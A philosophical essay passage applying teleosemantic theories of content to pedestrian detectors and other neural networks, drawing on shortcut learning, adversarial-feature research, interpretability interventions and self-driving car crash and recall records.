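In Waterbirds, a well-known example, networks sort pictures of birds into waterbirds and landbirds, and can use water in the background as the shortcut. *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations* (2025) shows a case where a network classified a landbird in front of water as a waterbird. The researchers used Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the parts of a picture that contributed most to an output, and concluded that the network relied on the water. In another of their cases, a network classified a small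 dog as a big one because the dog was outdoors.

People found these mistakes because they had pictures in which the bird and the background didn't match. As *ShortcutProbe* (2025) points out, a high score alone doesn't show whether a network is robust or "right for the wrong reasons". The shortcut is also hard to identify unless somebody has labelled the backgrounds as well as the birds. An engineer who had never thought of crossings would have no reason to label them.

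Newer tests suggest that the problem is far from solved. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) introduces a set of synthetic pictures of sedans, minivans, SUVs and pickup trucks in urban, highway, rural and off-road settings. It divides the 16 combinations of vehicle and setting between training and testing so that the setting is a misleading guide to the vehicle type. Most of the standard methods tested failed almost completely. The only existing method that did well had access to the true outlines of the vehicles. The paper's own method uses a small learned detector to separate each vehicle from its background, and matched the best existing method in overall accuracy.

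Both successful methods added information about which part of the picture was the vehicle, which the labels didn't contain. We should expect this if the loss is nearly the same whether the model responds to "pickup truck" or to "off-road", as long as the two occur together. Swapping the backgrounds breaks the association, so training can favour a response to the vehicle over a response to the setting.

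Larger models use shortcuts too. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested large vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, on misleading associations in realistic scenes. Further training on synthetic examples helped the models with misleading associations they hadn't seen before, but lowered their overall performance. The paper suggests that the models may fundamentally rely on shortcuts. If so, removing a shortcut also removes information that was useful most of the time, as the crossing was in 95 per cent of the original pictures.

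### Patterns that people can't see

Some useful features are invisible to people. An adversarial example is a picture that someone has altered, often too slightly for people to notice, to make a network misclassify it. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that such alterations exploit faint patterns that actually help to predict the label.

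They define a feature as a function f that assigns a number to each picture, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. If y is 1 for one class and −1 for the other, the usefulness of f is the average of y × f. The crossing rule is a feature in this sense, with f equal to 1 if there is a crossing and −1 if there isn't. Since y × f is 1 for 950 of the pictures and −1 for the other 50, the usefulness is (950 − 50)/1,000 = 0.9 in the first town, compared with 0 in the second.

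A useful feature is robust if it stays useful when an adversary may alter each picture within set limits, and non-robust if it doesn't. Ilyas and colleagues stress that minimizing the ordinary loss doesn't distinguish between the two kinds, because only a feature's usefulness affects it. A robust feature can still be the wrong one. The feature "crossing" is a shortcut, but it is probably robust, because painting a crossing into a picture takes a large change.

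Their main experiment started with an ordinary trained network. For each training picture, they chose a target class and altered the picture slightly until the network assigned it to that class. They then relabelled the picture with the target class, so a picture that still looked like a dog to a person might be labelled "cat". They trained new networks on only these pictures and tested them on unaltered, correctly labelled ones. They ran the experiment on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of small pictures, and on a restricted version of ImageNet.

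| Training pictures | Correct on CIFAR-10 | Correct on restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with a random target class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with a target class fixed by the original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

If every dog is relabelled "cat", a network that learns from the visible shapes will call real dogs cats and do worse than chance. The networks in the last row did much better than chance, so they must have learned from the faint patterns, which also occur in unaltered pictures.

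Eric Wallace objected that the new networks were only picking up what the first network had learned, since its classifications had determined the alterations. Buckner (2020), in *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning*, reports that Ilyas and colleagues conceded this but thought it harmless, because only non-robust features could leak through in this way.

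*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) offers another explanation, based on the idea that networks pack more features into a layer than it has dimensions. This packing, called superposition, makes features interfere with one another, so an attacker can change one feature by slightly changing all those it overlaps with. In toy models, the researchers found that changing the amount of superposition changed robustness, and vice versa. For ResNet18, an image recognition network, they could test only the effect of robustness on superposition.

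The two explanations may be compatible. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) argues that adversarial training, which means training on attacked pictures, makes a network drop non-robust features. The network then has fewer features to represent, which reduces superposition. On a synthetic dataset where the researchers knew which features were robust, the network dropped exactly the non-robust ones.

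An output's content depends on which explanation is right in a given case. Suppose an attack makes a detector output PEDESTRIAN for an empty road by adding a faint pattern that really does accompany people. Responding to that pattern helped to lower the loss, so training selected for it. But if the attack works only through interference between features, the response is a side effect, like the heart's thump, and training did not select for it. The output would then be false even on Neander's account.

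When training did select for the pattern, Neander's verdict depends on where the pattern is. Buckner describes an experiment in which a face-recognition network took a woman wearing specially patterned glasses for a male colleague 88 per cent of the time. If similar markings on a roadside box triggered a pedestrian detector, the box would have a feature that the detector had been trained to respond to, so Neander's theory might count the output as correct. The output would be harder to count as correct if somebody had altered only the digital image, because nothing in the road would have the feature. On theories that start from what braking is for, both outputs are false.

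Buckner argues that the debate about whether these patterns are real or just noise overlooks the possibility that they are artefacts. An artefact is a systematic pattern created by an interaction between our instruments and the world, such as the change in pitch of a passing train's horn. A naive listener might conclude that the horn itself had changed, but someone who understands the effect can use it to measure the train's speed.

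He adds that if we define artefacts as errors, whether something is an artefact can depend on our purpose. Some ways of approximating a signal overshoot wherever the signal jumps. The overshoot could help someone pick out the phases of a heartbeat, but it could cause serious mistakes for someone measuring the heart's voltage to set a pacemaker. Motion blur produced by a car's camera may be similar. It could be good evidence that something is walking ahead but a poor guide to its width.

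A feature isn't wrong just because people can't see it or because the camera helped to make it. Buckner compares such features to the colours that many animals can see and most people can't. Someone verifying a car has more reason to care whether the feature will keep appearing when people are present. Buckner suggests that we need to know where a feature comes from before we rely on it.

### What probes and interventions can show

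Engineers who suspect a shortcut can look inside the network, for example by training a probe like those that read the board from Othello-GPT's internal activity. Suppose a hidden layer registers crossings and nothing else. A probe trained to read "person" from this layer would be correct on 95 per cent of the original pictures but only 50 per cent of those from the second town. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of this kind of research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that we have to consider carefully what follows from finding information in a network. Here, the probe's success on the original pictures wouldn't show that the network detects people, or even that it uses the information the probe finds.

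Interventions, such as those on Othello-GPT's internal activity, provide better evidence because they test whether the output depends on that activity. Suppose we run the detector on an empty crossing and record the activity of some hidden units. We then run it on an empty stretch of road, where it normally reports nothing, while holding those units at the recorded values. If it now sends PEDESTRIAN, the units carry information about crossings and the output depends on them. If we repeat this with a recording from a picture of a person away from any crossing, the output won't change in a network that follows the crossing rule.

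Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, call this an interchange intervention. They use interventions to define what it is for a complicated system L to implement a simpler causal model H. There must be a translation τ from the states of L to the states of H, and a translation ω from changes in L to changes in H, such that

τ(Run(L after change i)) = Run(H after change ω(i)).

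In other words, changing the network, running it and translating the result gives the same answer as making the corresponding change in the simple model and running that. One of their examples is a small network that implements a circuit with four inputs. The circuit checks whether the first two inputs match, whether the last two match, and whether these two answers match. The first check corresponds to a pair of hidden units in the network, rather than a single unit, and the two units are equal exactly when the first two inputs match.

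Two simple models of the detector are "a person causes PEDESTRIAN" and "a crossing causes PEDESTRIAN". If people and crossings coincide in all the pictures the testers use, both models can pass, because interchange interventions use only the internal states those pictures produce. Fodor's problem therefore affects the evidence as well as the function. But it is easier to solve for the detector than for the frog, because testers can photograph an empty crossing and run the network on it, while nobody can rerun the frog's evolutionary history.

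Interventions also depend on how we divide the network into parts. Geiger and colleagues show that the same system can sometimes be translated into a model with different variables, and they warn that allowing too many translations may lead to too many claims about what is represented.

Even a successful intervention doesn't establish that anything is wrong. The definition of implementation requires the network and the simple model to behave alike, whether or not that behavior is an error. A detector that follows the crossing rule implements "a crossing causes PEDESTRIAN" perfectly.

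Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, offers conditions for representation itself, and notes that Harding made a similar proposal in 2023. A system's internal state represents a feature if four conditions hold:

- the state carries information about the feature,
- the system can exploit this information,
- exploiting it enables the system to behave robustly in relation to the feature, and
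- the state plays a causal role in the mechanism that produces this behaviour.

The crossing network's hidden state easily meets these conditions for crossings. In the original pictures, it also carries about 0.71 bits of information about whether a pedestrian is present, out of a possible 1 bit. But the network's behaviour towards people is hardly robust, since it would miss someone who walked ten metres away from the crossing, so the state probably fails the third condition for people. It could still represent them, because Yetman offers the conditions as jointly sufficient and doesn't claim that they are necessary.

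None of the four conditions refers to error either. Yetman deliberately avoids tying representation to success, because someone who always held a map of Toronto upside down would reliably get lost but still have a map. An intervention can at least imitate an error by giving the network the internal state that an occupied crossing normally causes while the camera shows an empty road. The later layers will then react as if the usual cause were present. But that cause could be either the person or the crossing. To decide which one the state is supposed to stand for, we need something besides the network's present behaviour, such as its history or purpose.

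### Is the feature used the feature selected for?

In the crossing example, the answer is mostly yes. Responding to crossings lowered the loss, which helps explain why the weights behind this response persisted. But it lowered the loss only because people were usually at crossings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar biological case. A change in the haemoglobin of some antelopes let them take up more oxygen, so they could climb higher and reach richer pasture, which improved their health. All of these effects helped the change get selected, so each has some claim to be its function.

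Assigning the candidates to different states of the network could reconcile them. A hidden state that responds to crossings could mean "a crossing is there", while the output means "a person is there". At an empty crossing, the hidden state would be true and the output false, and the error would arise in the step between them. This fits Shea's view that earlier layers can represent visible features while the output represents a category. Neander would probably still say that the output is about crossings.

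A network can also keep a feature that it no longer uses. Emus have wings because selection once favoured them for flight, but according to the encyclopedia, flight is no longer their function. Some philosophers therefore count only recent selection when assigning functions. Suppose the engineers retrain the detector on pictures in which crossings carry no information about pedestrians. The hidden units might still register crossings even though the output no longer depends on them. A probe would still find the crossings, but intervening on those units would not change the output. If only recent selection counts, the units would eventually lose their function of helping to detect pedestrians.

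A commenter on *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* offers an alternative that doesn't rely on history, arguing that a "horse" state triggered by a cow at night is mistaken only if it leads to bad predictions, for example about what a torch would reveal. This would work for a car that used PEDESTRIAN to predict that something ahead will move at walking pace, because the prediction would soon fail if the crossing were empty. The simple car's planner only brakes and makes no such prediction, so we can't use this proposal to decide whether its symbol is mistaken.

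The engineers can also favour the wrong feature when they choose between versions. Suppose version A follows the crossing rule, while version B responds to people and is right 92 per cent of the time, wherever the people are. If the validation pictures come from the same streets as the training pictures, A scores 95 per cent, and the engineers reject B in the belief that A is the better pedestrian detector. If the validation pictures came from the second town, A would score 50 per cent and they would keep B.

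## When does a misdetection count as a misrepresentation?

A detector's output is a misdetection if it disagrees with the reference answer used in testing, normally a label. It is a misrepresentation if its content is false. The detector malfunctions if it fails to perform its function. A validation score measures how often outputs agree with the labels. It doesn't show how often they are true, because labels can be wrong, or whether the detector was working properly.

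### Working properly and getting it right

Whether something has malfunctioned depends partly on the situation. A detector whose function is to find people in clear pictures hasn't malfunctioned if it misses someone because a coat is covering the camera.

Ordinary mistakes in good conditions are less clear. Suppose engineers choose a detector that finds 98 of every 100 people in daylight. When it misses one of the other two, it fails to perform its function on that occasion, but nothing in it is broken. It seems more useful to call a detector faulty only if it does worse than the version the engineers selected would have done in the same situation. If every miss counted as a malfunction, even detectors that work as designed would malfunction regularly. One drawback of this standard is that a design can't be faulty if it was never good enough.

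Philosophers often distinguish working properly from being correct. Mann and Pain (2021), in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, quote several who do, including John Haugeland, who contrasts functioning properly as a carrier of information with getting things right. Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin use this distinction to object to teleosemantics. They accept that selection can give a state the function of guiding responses to things, and that the state can fail, but they deny that having this function makes it true or false. On their view, by analogy, the car shouldn't have braked at the roadside post, but its PEDESTRIAN output wasn't false.

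Mann and Pain reply that the objection does not distinguish correlation from correspondence. A correlation holds between types, such as tree rings and years of age, whereas a correspondence holds between one tree's rings and that tree's age. Millikan's theory relies on correspondence, so a particular signal can be false even if signals of its type correlate well with what they stand for.

One of their examples is a car whose headlights come on when a sensor registers that the light has dropped below a threshold. If mud covers the sensor at noon, the sensor responds as designed to the little light that reaches it, but its signal is false because it isn't dark outside. If the sensor signals darkness at night but a bulb has blown, the signal is true even though the road stays dark. Hutto and Myin could still reserve the word "true" for beliefs and statements, but that wouldn't affect the verifier's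 proof.

The three judgements about a detector can vary independently. Suppose that a PEDESTRIAN message with a position means that a person is at that position, and that a memory fault makes one detector repeat the same message whatever its camera records.

| Label | Content | Detector | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees | True | Sound | A person is crossing, and the annotator marked her |
| Agrees | True | Faulty | The stuck message happens to match a person whom the annotator marked |
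| Agrees | False | Sound | The annotator and the detector both took a mannequin for a person |
| Agrees | False | Faulty | The stuck message happens to match a mannequin labelled "pedestrian" |
| Disagrees | True | Sound | The detector finds a person whom the annotator overlooked |
| Disagrees | True | Faulty | The stuck message happens to match a person whom the annotator overlooked |
| Disagrees | False | Sound | A mirror makes someone on the pavement appear to be in the road |
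| Disagrees | False | Faulty | The stuck message arrives on an empty road |

The mirror is a case of abnormal conditions. Because it is being carried on a lorry, the camera receives the same light as if the person were standing in the road. The detector processes this light exactly as the selected version would, as it did with the cardboard cutout. The stuck detector, by contrast, is sometimes right by luck. It would score perfectly on a test that used only pictures with a person at the repeated position.

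Not every theory allows all eight combinations. If the labels determine what the detector is supposed to output, an output is true exactly when it agrees with its label, so only four combinations remain. On Neander's theory, the outputs for the mannequin and perhaps the mirror would be true, like the output at the cutout. A sound detector would then produce fewer false outputs, so a false output would be better evidence of a fault.

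### When most alarms are false

Suppose a tester runs a detector on 10,000 frames, 100 of which show a pedestrian. Its hit rate is 98 per cent, so it sends PEDESTRIAN in 98 of those frames and misses 2. Its false alarm rate is 2 per cent, so it also sends PEDESTRIAN in 198 of the 9,900 frames without one. About two thirds of its 296 alarms are therefore false.

The most-frequent-cause rule, which made the vervets' "eagle" call mean "cloud", also has trouble with this detector. If posts caused all 198 false alarms, PEDESTRIAN would mean "post", and the 98 hits would be the errors. If posts caused only 60, shadows 50, litter bins 48 and signs 40, pedestrians would be the most frequent cause, and the symbol would mean "pedestrian", as the engineers intended. But if we counted posts, bins and signs together as street furniture, they would account for 148 alarms, and the symbol would mean "street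 furniture". The rule doesn't specify how finely to divide the causes.

The meaning of an alarm would also vary from street to street. On a street where 5,000 of the 10,000 frames showed a pedestrian, the same detector would produce 4,900 hits and 100 false alarms. Only 2 per cent of its alarms would be false, so pedestrians would be their most frequent cause.

A selected function depends instead on why the engineers kept the system. Suppose each frame is a separate scene, and the engineers count a needless stop as 1 unit of harm and hitting a pedestrian as 1,000. Without the braking system, the total harm is 100 × 1,000 = 100,000. With it, 2 missed pedestrians and 198 needless stops add up to 2 × 1,000 + 198 = 2,198. If the system braked only for the false alarms, the total would be 100,198, which is worse than no system. So all of the benefit comes from the 98 times it braked for a person,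 and the engineers accept the harm from the needless stops. Each false alarm is an error, however common false alarms are, because braking then didn't do what the engineers kept the system for.

Engineers can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, the score above which the detector sends PEDESTRIAN, but the detector then misses more pedestrians. Suppose a higher threshold gives 90 hits, 10 misses and 30 false alarms. Only a quarter of the alarms are now false, but the harm rises to 10 × 1,000 + 30 = 10,030. Engineers who count a miss as 1,000 times as harmful as a false alarm should therefore prefer the lower threshold, even though most of its alarms are false.

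If posts caused all the false alarms, moving the threshold would change the symbol's most frequent cause from posts to people. On the teleosemantic account, the symbol's content stays the same and only the proportion of true outputs changes. Moving the threshold could still cause a malfunction. If a technician raised it by mistake, the detector would miss more people than the version the engineers selected, even though the network's weights were the same.

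The mere chance of a pedestrian doesn't explain how braking saved anyone. This is a reason to doubt that an alarm at such a low threshold means only "there may be a pedestrian", which could be true in front of a post. That reading is more plausible if the detector sends its score to the planner and the planner uses it as a probability. An output of 0.3 might then mean that the probability of a pedestrian is 0.3, and an empty road wouldn't make it false. A tester would need many frames with that score to find out whether about 30 per cent of them showed a pedestrian.

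### The wrong class and the wrong place

If the detector sends CYCLIST for someone on foot, the tester typically records two errors, a false cyclist and a missed pedestrian. On a theory that bases content on the planner's needs, whether the output is false depends on how the planner uses CYCLIST and PEDESTRIAN. If it brakes in exactly the same way for both, there is little reason to give them different contents. Both might mean that a person is there, and the output would then be true. But if the planner predicts that cyclists will continue along their lane at five metres per second, CYCLIST has to correspond to something that moves like a cyclist, so it is false of a person walking across the road.

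Position errors come in degrees, but testers often turn them into a yes-or-no verdict. They divide the area shared by the detector's box and the labelled box by the total area the two boxes cover, and count a hit if the ratio is at least, for example, 0.5. If both boxes are 40 pixels wide and equally tall, and one is shifted sideways by d pixels, the ratio is (40 − d)/(40 + d), which is about 0.51 for 13 pixels and 0.48 for 14. Increasing the shift from 13 to 14 pixels therefore turns a hit into a false alarm and a miss, although the extra pixel represents just over a centimetre if the box fits a person half a metre wide.

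The output's content does not change at the 0.5 threshold. The output could give a person's exact position and be more or less accurate, or it could mean that a person is within some distance of that position and be true or false. The first reading fits Millikan's idea of a rule that maps each signal to a state of affairs. The second may be more useful to a verifier, who could set that distance from the margin that the planner leaves when it stops. Neither reading requires a threshold of 0.5, though engineers who choose between versions by a score based on that threshold have no reason to favour a version that places its boxes more exactly than the threshold requires.

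A box can even match the label perfectly while the position in the message is badly wrong. A child 1.2 metres tall and 16 metres away has the same height in the image as an adult 1.8 metres tall and 24 metres away. If the module calculates distance from image height using a fixed height of 1.8 metres for everyone, it will place the child 8 metres too far away. The message will be false, but a tester who compares boxes will record a hit. The simple car needs 15 metres to stop, so it could stop for the child if it braked at once, but the planner might delay braking because of the false position.

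Position errors also show why carrying information isn't enough for correct representation. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) compare someone with normal sight to someone whose glasses flip the image. The second person reaches left for things on the right, yet their internal states carry just as much information about the scene. If representing were only carrying information, we couldn't attribute this mistake to misrepresentation. A software error that swapped left and right would likewise make a detector's positions false without destroying any information. If the engineers then changed the planner to swap them back, and kept the detector with the changed planner because the combination worked, the same positions would become correct.

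### What the absence of an output means

In the two frames with a missed pedestrian, the detector sends nothing and the planner keeps the car moving. Did the detector misrepresent the road as clear, or did it only fail to represent the pedestrian?

On Millikan's theory, there is a case for calling a missed obstacle a misrepresentation. When the detector is silent, the car drives on, which gets the passengers where they want to go without hurting anyone only if the road is clear. The engineers also chose the detector partly because it stays silent on empty roads, since a car that braked constantly would be useless. So it seems the planner can do its job only if silence corresponds to a clear road.

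But the simple planner would also drive on if somebody cut the detector's cable, and it would be odd to call that absence of a signal a message. Similarly, beavers keep feeding when none of them slaps its tail, but they would presumably feed in the same way if beavers had never signalled at all, so the absence of a tail slap might mean nothing.

A different design would remove the doubt. Suppose the detector sends a list of pedestrians ten times a second, even when the list is empty, and the planner stops the car if no list arrives for half a second. The detector now produces an empty list when it finds no one, and the planner needs that list to keep the car moving. An empty list means there is no pedestrian in the area the detector covers, so it is false if the detector misses one. If the planner also steers through gaps between the people on a list, it relies on the list being complete,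 so a list that gives one person's position correctly but omits another person is false too.

Reliability alone doesn't give silence this meaning. In the example, the detector is silent in 9,704 frames, and all but 2 of them (about 99.98 per cent) show no pedestrian. But a detector that never sent anything would be silent in all 10,000 frames, and 99 per cent of those would also show no pedestrian.

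When a detector reports no person, it also matters which area the report covers. "No person is visible" can be true while "no person is there" is false, for example when someone is behind a parked van. A planner that drives past the van at full speed treats "no person is visible" as if it meant "no person is there."

Something like this seems to have happened to a Waymo driverless taxi. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, the company updated its software after a collision in which a car followed a police officer's directions and something then temporarily blocked the officer from view. AutoSpies, a motoring news site, adds in *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* that the officer had stopped the car, which moved off when it could no longer see him and the junction looked clear. Neither article describes the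 messages inside the car. If one component reported that no officer was visible, that report was correct, and the error was to treat it as permission to go.

### The Tempe collision

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from a crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) later published a record of what the car's software had registered. The system classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", and then predicted its path. The table follows the NTSB's record, where "left lane" means the lane next to the car's own.

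| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the left lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
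| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane and fully in its path |

The output "vehicle" was false on any natural reading. "Bicycle" is harder to judge because there was a bicycle. If the output meant only that a bicycle was there, it was true. But the path-prediction component usually predicted that a bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along the lane, which makes sense if someone is riding it. If this use determines the content, "bicycle" meant something like "a cyclist is riding there" and was false.

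"Other" was the system's class for unknown objects. The label was true if it meant only that the system hadn't identified the object. But the path predictor treated every such object as stationary. If this had worked in the past because most unidentified objects stayed where they were, "other" might mean "a stationary object is there" under a theory based on the consumer's needs, and that was false. The classifier's output would then count as false because of a bad assumption the designers built into the predictor, which is awkward for anyone who wants to know which component to repair.

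The system's predictions that the woman would stay still or travel along the left lane were clearly false, and they partly resulted from its design. Whenever an object's class changed, the system discarded the record of where the object had been and treated it as new, so it kept losing the evidence that she was walking steadily across the road. The designers also had not programmed the system to predict by default that pedestrians would cross away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing from someone's observed movement, but only while it continued to classify them as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

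The investigators' two accounts differ slightly on why the system misclassified her. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* attributes the failure to the lack of a crosswalk and a design that didn't consider jaywalkers. The main report treats the misclassification as separate from that design assumption, since the system could identify pedestrians but wouldn't expect them to jaywalk.

The false predictions used up time that the car needed to stop. At 2.5 seconds before impact, it was travelling at about 19.9 metres per second, a little under 50 metres from the point of impact. The system limited ordinary braking to a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, which could build up by at most 5 metres per second squared each second. Within those limits, and with no delay, the car could have stopped in about 42 metres. At 1.2 seconds before impact, it needed at least 27 metres to stop and had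 only about 22.

By then, the system had detected that she was in its path, so false content doesn't explain what it did next. Its designers were worried about false alarms, so they had made it suppress braking for one second in such an emergency, during which it could check the hazard or the operator could take over. After that, it planned only a gradual slowdown, because the designers hadn't allowed it to brake hard merely to make an unavoidable collision less severe. The operator, whose job was to intervene, had been looking down until about a second before impact.

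The system reported no sensor or system failures on that trip, so it probably didn't malfunction when judged against the version that Uber had selected. The conditions also weren't abnormal in any way that would excuse it. Uber allowed testing at night, its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its operators occasionally met people crossing away from crosswalks. NTSB concluded that the company hadn't adequately managed a risk it should have anticipated. This case shows the drawback of the narrow standard for malfunction, since the software worked as designed but the design was inadequate for what the car was supposed to do.

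Uber later changed the system to keep an object's history when its class changed, and removed the one-second suppression. It reported that in a simulation using data from the crash, the new software classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. The new version included other changes, so the simulation doesn't show how much each change helped.

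### Smoke, fog, floods and road works

A more recent case involves Zoox, another operator of driverless taxis. On 20 June 2026, one of its empty cars drove into the scene of a fire, which was hidden by heavy smoke and not marked off with cones. The car braked hard while trying to steer away, then stopped. In July, Zoox recalled the software in 105 vehicles. According to its filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, the software "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke" in certain situations (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044*, 2026). Zoox knew of no other such event and identified no injuries.

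The smoke was an abnormal condition that hid the fire scene, so a sound component could have missed whatever was behind it. But the filing describes the remedy as enhancing an "existing capability" to detect smoke. A component with that function is supposed to report smoke, so the smoke doesn't excuse its failure to do so. It failed to perform its function, but this was a misrepresentation only if the car treated the absence of a report as meaning that the air was clear, or if another component reported a clear road. The filing leaves its space for the cause blank, so we can't tell whether either happened.

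NHTSA is investigating a similar question about Tesla's driver-assistance system, FSD. The system has a component that should recognise when poor visibility has degraded its performance. The agency is investigating whether this component fails, and lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. A pedestrian detector might miss someone in fog without being faulty, but fog is one of the conditions the visibility component exists to detect. The agency hasn't settled the matter, and NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, still refers to a "potential failure" of the component.

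NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that on 20 April a Waymo car detected flood water that might have been impassable, on a road with a limit of 40 miles per hour, and drove on at reduced speed. If the output meant that the water might be impassable, it was true and the response was wrong. A theory based on the consumer's needs could again make it hard to tell a false output from a wrong response. If engineers had kept the slowing response because it worked in shallow water, the output might mean "water that the car can cross slowly", and it would be false.

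Official documents for another Waymo recall don't separate perception from planning. On 18 May, seven of the company's cars drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributed this to giving the avoidance of other hazards too much priority "and/or" failing to recognise the construction zone. If a car recognised the zone and entered anyway, its perception may have been correct. If it didn't recognise the zone, its perception may have falsely represented the lane as open. The software update changed both recognition and priorities, so its success wouldn't show whether perception or planning had failed. To find out, an investigator would need a record of each car's internal outputs like the one from Tempe.

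## Can a verifier check what an output means?

After a crash, an investigator can ask for the car's logs. A verifier who examines a detector before anyone uses it may have only a file of weights and a computer to run it on. With enough tests, could they work out what PEDESTRIAN means? If teleosemantics is right, there is a short argument that they couldn't:

1. If a history of selection fixes what an output means, two networks with identical weights can have outputs that differ in meaning.
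2. Networks with identical weights respond identically to every input, so a verifier who examines only weights and behaviour must reach the same verdict about both.
3. If the outputs differ in meaning, the same verdict can't be right about both.
4. So if history fixes meaning, no method that examines only weights and behaviour can always determine what an output means.

More tests wouldn't help, because the two networks would give the same results in all of them. A verifier who assumes that a pedestrian detector's output is about people will often be right, but only because they already know why engineers build pedestrian detectors.

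### Swampman and the swamp network

Philosophers usually discuss the first premise through the Swampman thought experiment, which Donald Davidson introduced in 1987. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp and destroys Davidson, who is standing nearby. By coincidence, it also turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him. The replica moves into Davidson's house and seems to write philosophy articles, and nobody can tell the difference. Davidson thought the replica couldn't mean anything by the sounds it made. He also thought it couldn't recognise his friends, because it had never met them.

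Millikan, in *On Swampkinds*, points out that Swampman lacks both personal experience, which concerned Davidson, and an evolutionary history, which concerns her more. She thinks that thoughts need both to refer to anything. Without evolution, nothing determines whether Swampman's organs are working properly, except relative to an observer's interests, so if his brain would make good soup for cannibals, making soup is as much its function as thinking is.

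The equivalent of Swampman for a detector is a file of random numbers that happens to match a trained network's weights. This swamp network has no history of training or of engineers keeping earlier versions of it, so on a historical theory its outputs are neither true nor false.

Nobody will ever find a swamp network, meaning one whose weights match a trained network's by chance. A small detector might have 10 million weights of 32 bits each, and the chance that 320 million random bits match them all is 1 in 2 to the power of 320 million. If a verifier finds two identical files, someone has almost certainly copied one of them or repeated the same training. A copy has a history, so it is not a case like Swampman. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy specifies that no machine copied Swampman from Davidson, and the story depends on this.

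However, the first premise doesn't depend on the lightning example. When the mannequin factory bought the car's detector, the weights stayed the same but the meaning of the output changed. A verifier could discover this by looking at what the network is connected to, but even examining the whole car might not always be enough. Two manufacturers could build identical cars and keep the same detector and planner for different reasons, one because the system avoids people and the other because it avoids solid objects of any kind. An output triggered by a cardboard cutout could then be false in the first manufacturer's car and true in the second's.

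The verifier might instead compare the network with a detector whose outputs they already understand. Researchers measure such similarity by checking whether two networks treat the same pairs of pictures as alike. Landau and Keren object that this shows only that the networks organise information in similar ways, not what any state represents. They also cite Gröger and colleagues, who proved in 2026 that larger networks offer more opportunities for accidental matches. When Gröger's team corrected for this, much of the similarity found in earlier work disappeared. Probes and interventions reveal more about how a network works, but they too would give the same results for both networks.

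### Accepting that history matters

Millikan and Neander accept that Swampman has no thoughts and reject the common intuition that he does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains their view by analogy with water. In 1700, someone could easily have imagined water that wasn't H2O, although many philosophers now think such water is impossible. Similarly, thoughts might be historical by nature even if this isn't obvious to us. Neander adds that nothing in nature is as intricately organised for a task as Swampman without a process of design, such as natural selection. We are therefore used to inferring functions from appearances, and this misleads us when a story removes that process.

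Papineau allows that Swampman might have thoughts. He takes teleosemantics to be a claim about what thoughts are in the actual world, where there are no Swampmen. The philosopher Peter Schulte replies that a theory can't reduce thoughts to selected states if thoughts without selection are possible.

The answer matters less for a detector than for Swampman. People resist the conclusion that Swampman's states lack content partly because he might be conscious. If he has a sensation of red, it presumably seems to him that something is red, and this looks like a state with content. Few people would attribute sensations to a braking system.

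The swamp network would be just as safe as the trained network it matches. Millikan calls a group a "real kind" if there is a good reason why studying some members teaches us about others. Her examples include species and, more roughly, 1969 Plymouth Valiants. She grants that Davidson and Swampman also form such a kind, because their inner constitution is the same. A verifier could therefore apply every test result for the trained network to the swamp network, but not the claim that the trained network is *for* detecting people.

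On Shea's more accommodating view, as Landau and Keren describe it, a new Swampman's states have no settled content but would acquire it as he learned from feedback. A swamp network with frozen weights wouldn't learn, but people could still select it. Suppose a verifier tested it on 1,000 pictures and the manufacturer installed it because of its score. If such choices confer functions, the network's history as a pedestrian detector would start with the verifier's test.

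### Functions that depend less on history

Other philosophers still tie content to function but try to define function without history. In *Teleosemantics without Etiology*, Nanay (2014) proposes a modal theory, which defines functions by what would happen in other possible situations. A trait has the function of doing something if doing it would contribute to the organism's fitness. A heart that can't pump, or Swampman's heart, therefore has the function of pumping, because pumping would contribute to fitness. Similarly, a state represents X if carrying information about X would contribute to fitness. Nanay applies this only to states that guide action directly, such as those that represent a cup's position, size and weight when someone reaches for it.

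He abandons history mainly because historical theories seem circular. On those theories, a heart gets its function from what earlier hearts did, but those earlier organs seem to count as hearts only because of their function. This is less of a problem for software. Version 8 of a detector may count as the same kind of thing as version 7 because engineers made it by copying and changing version 7.

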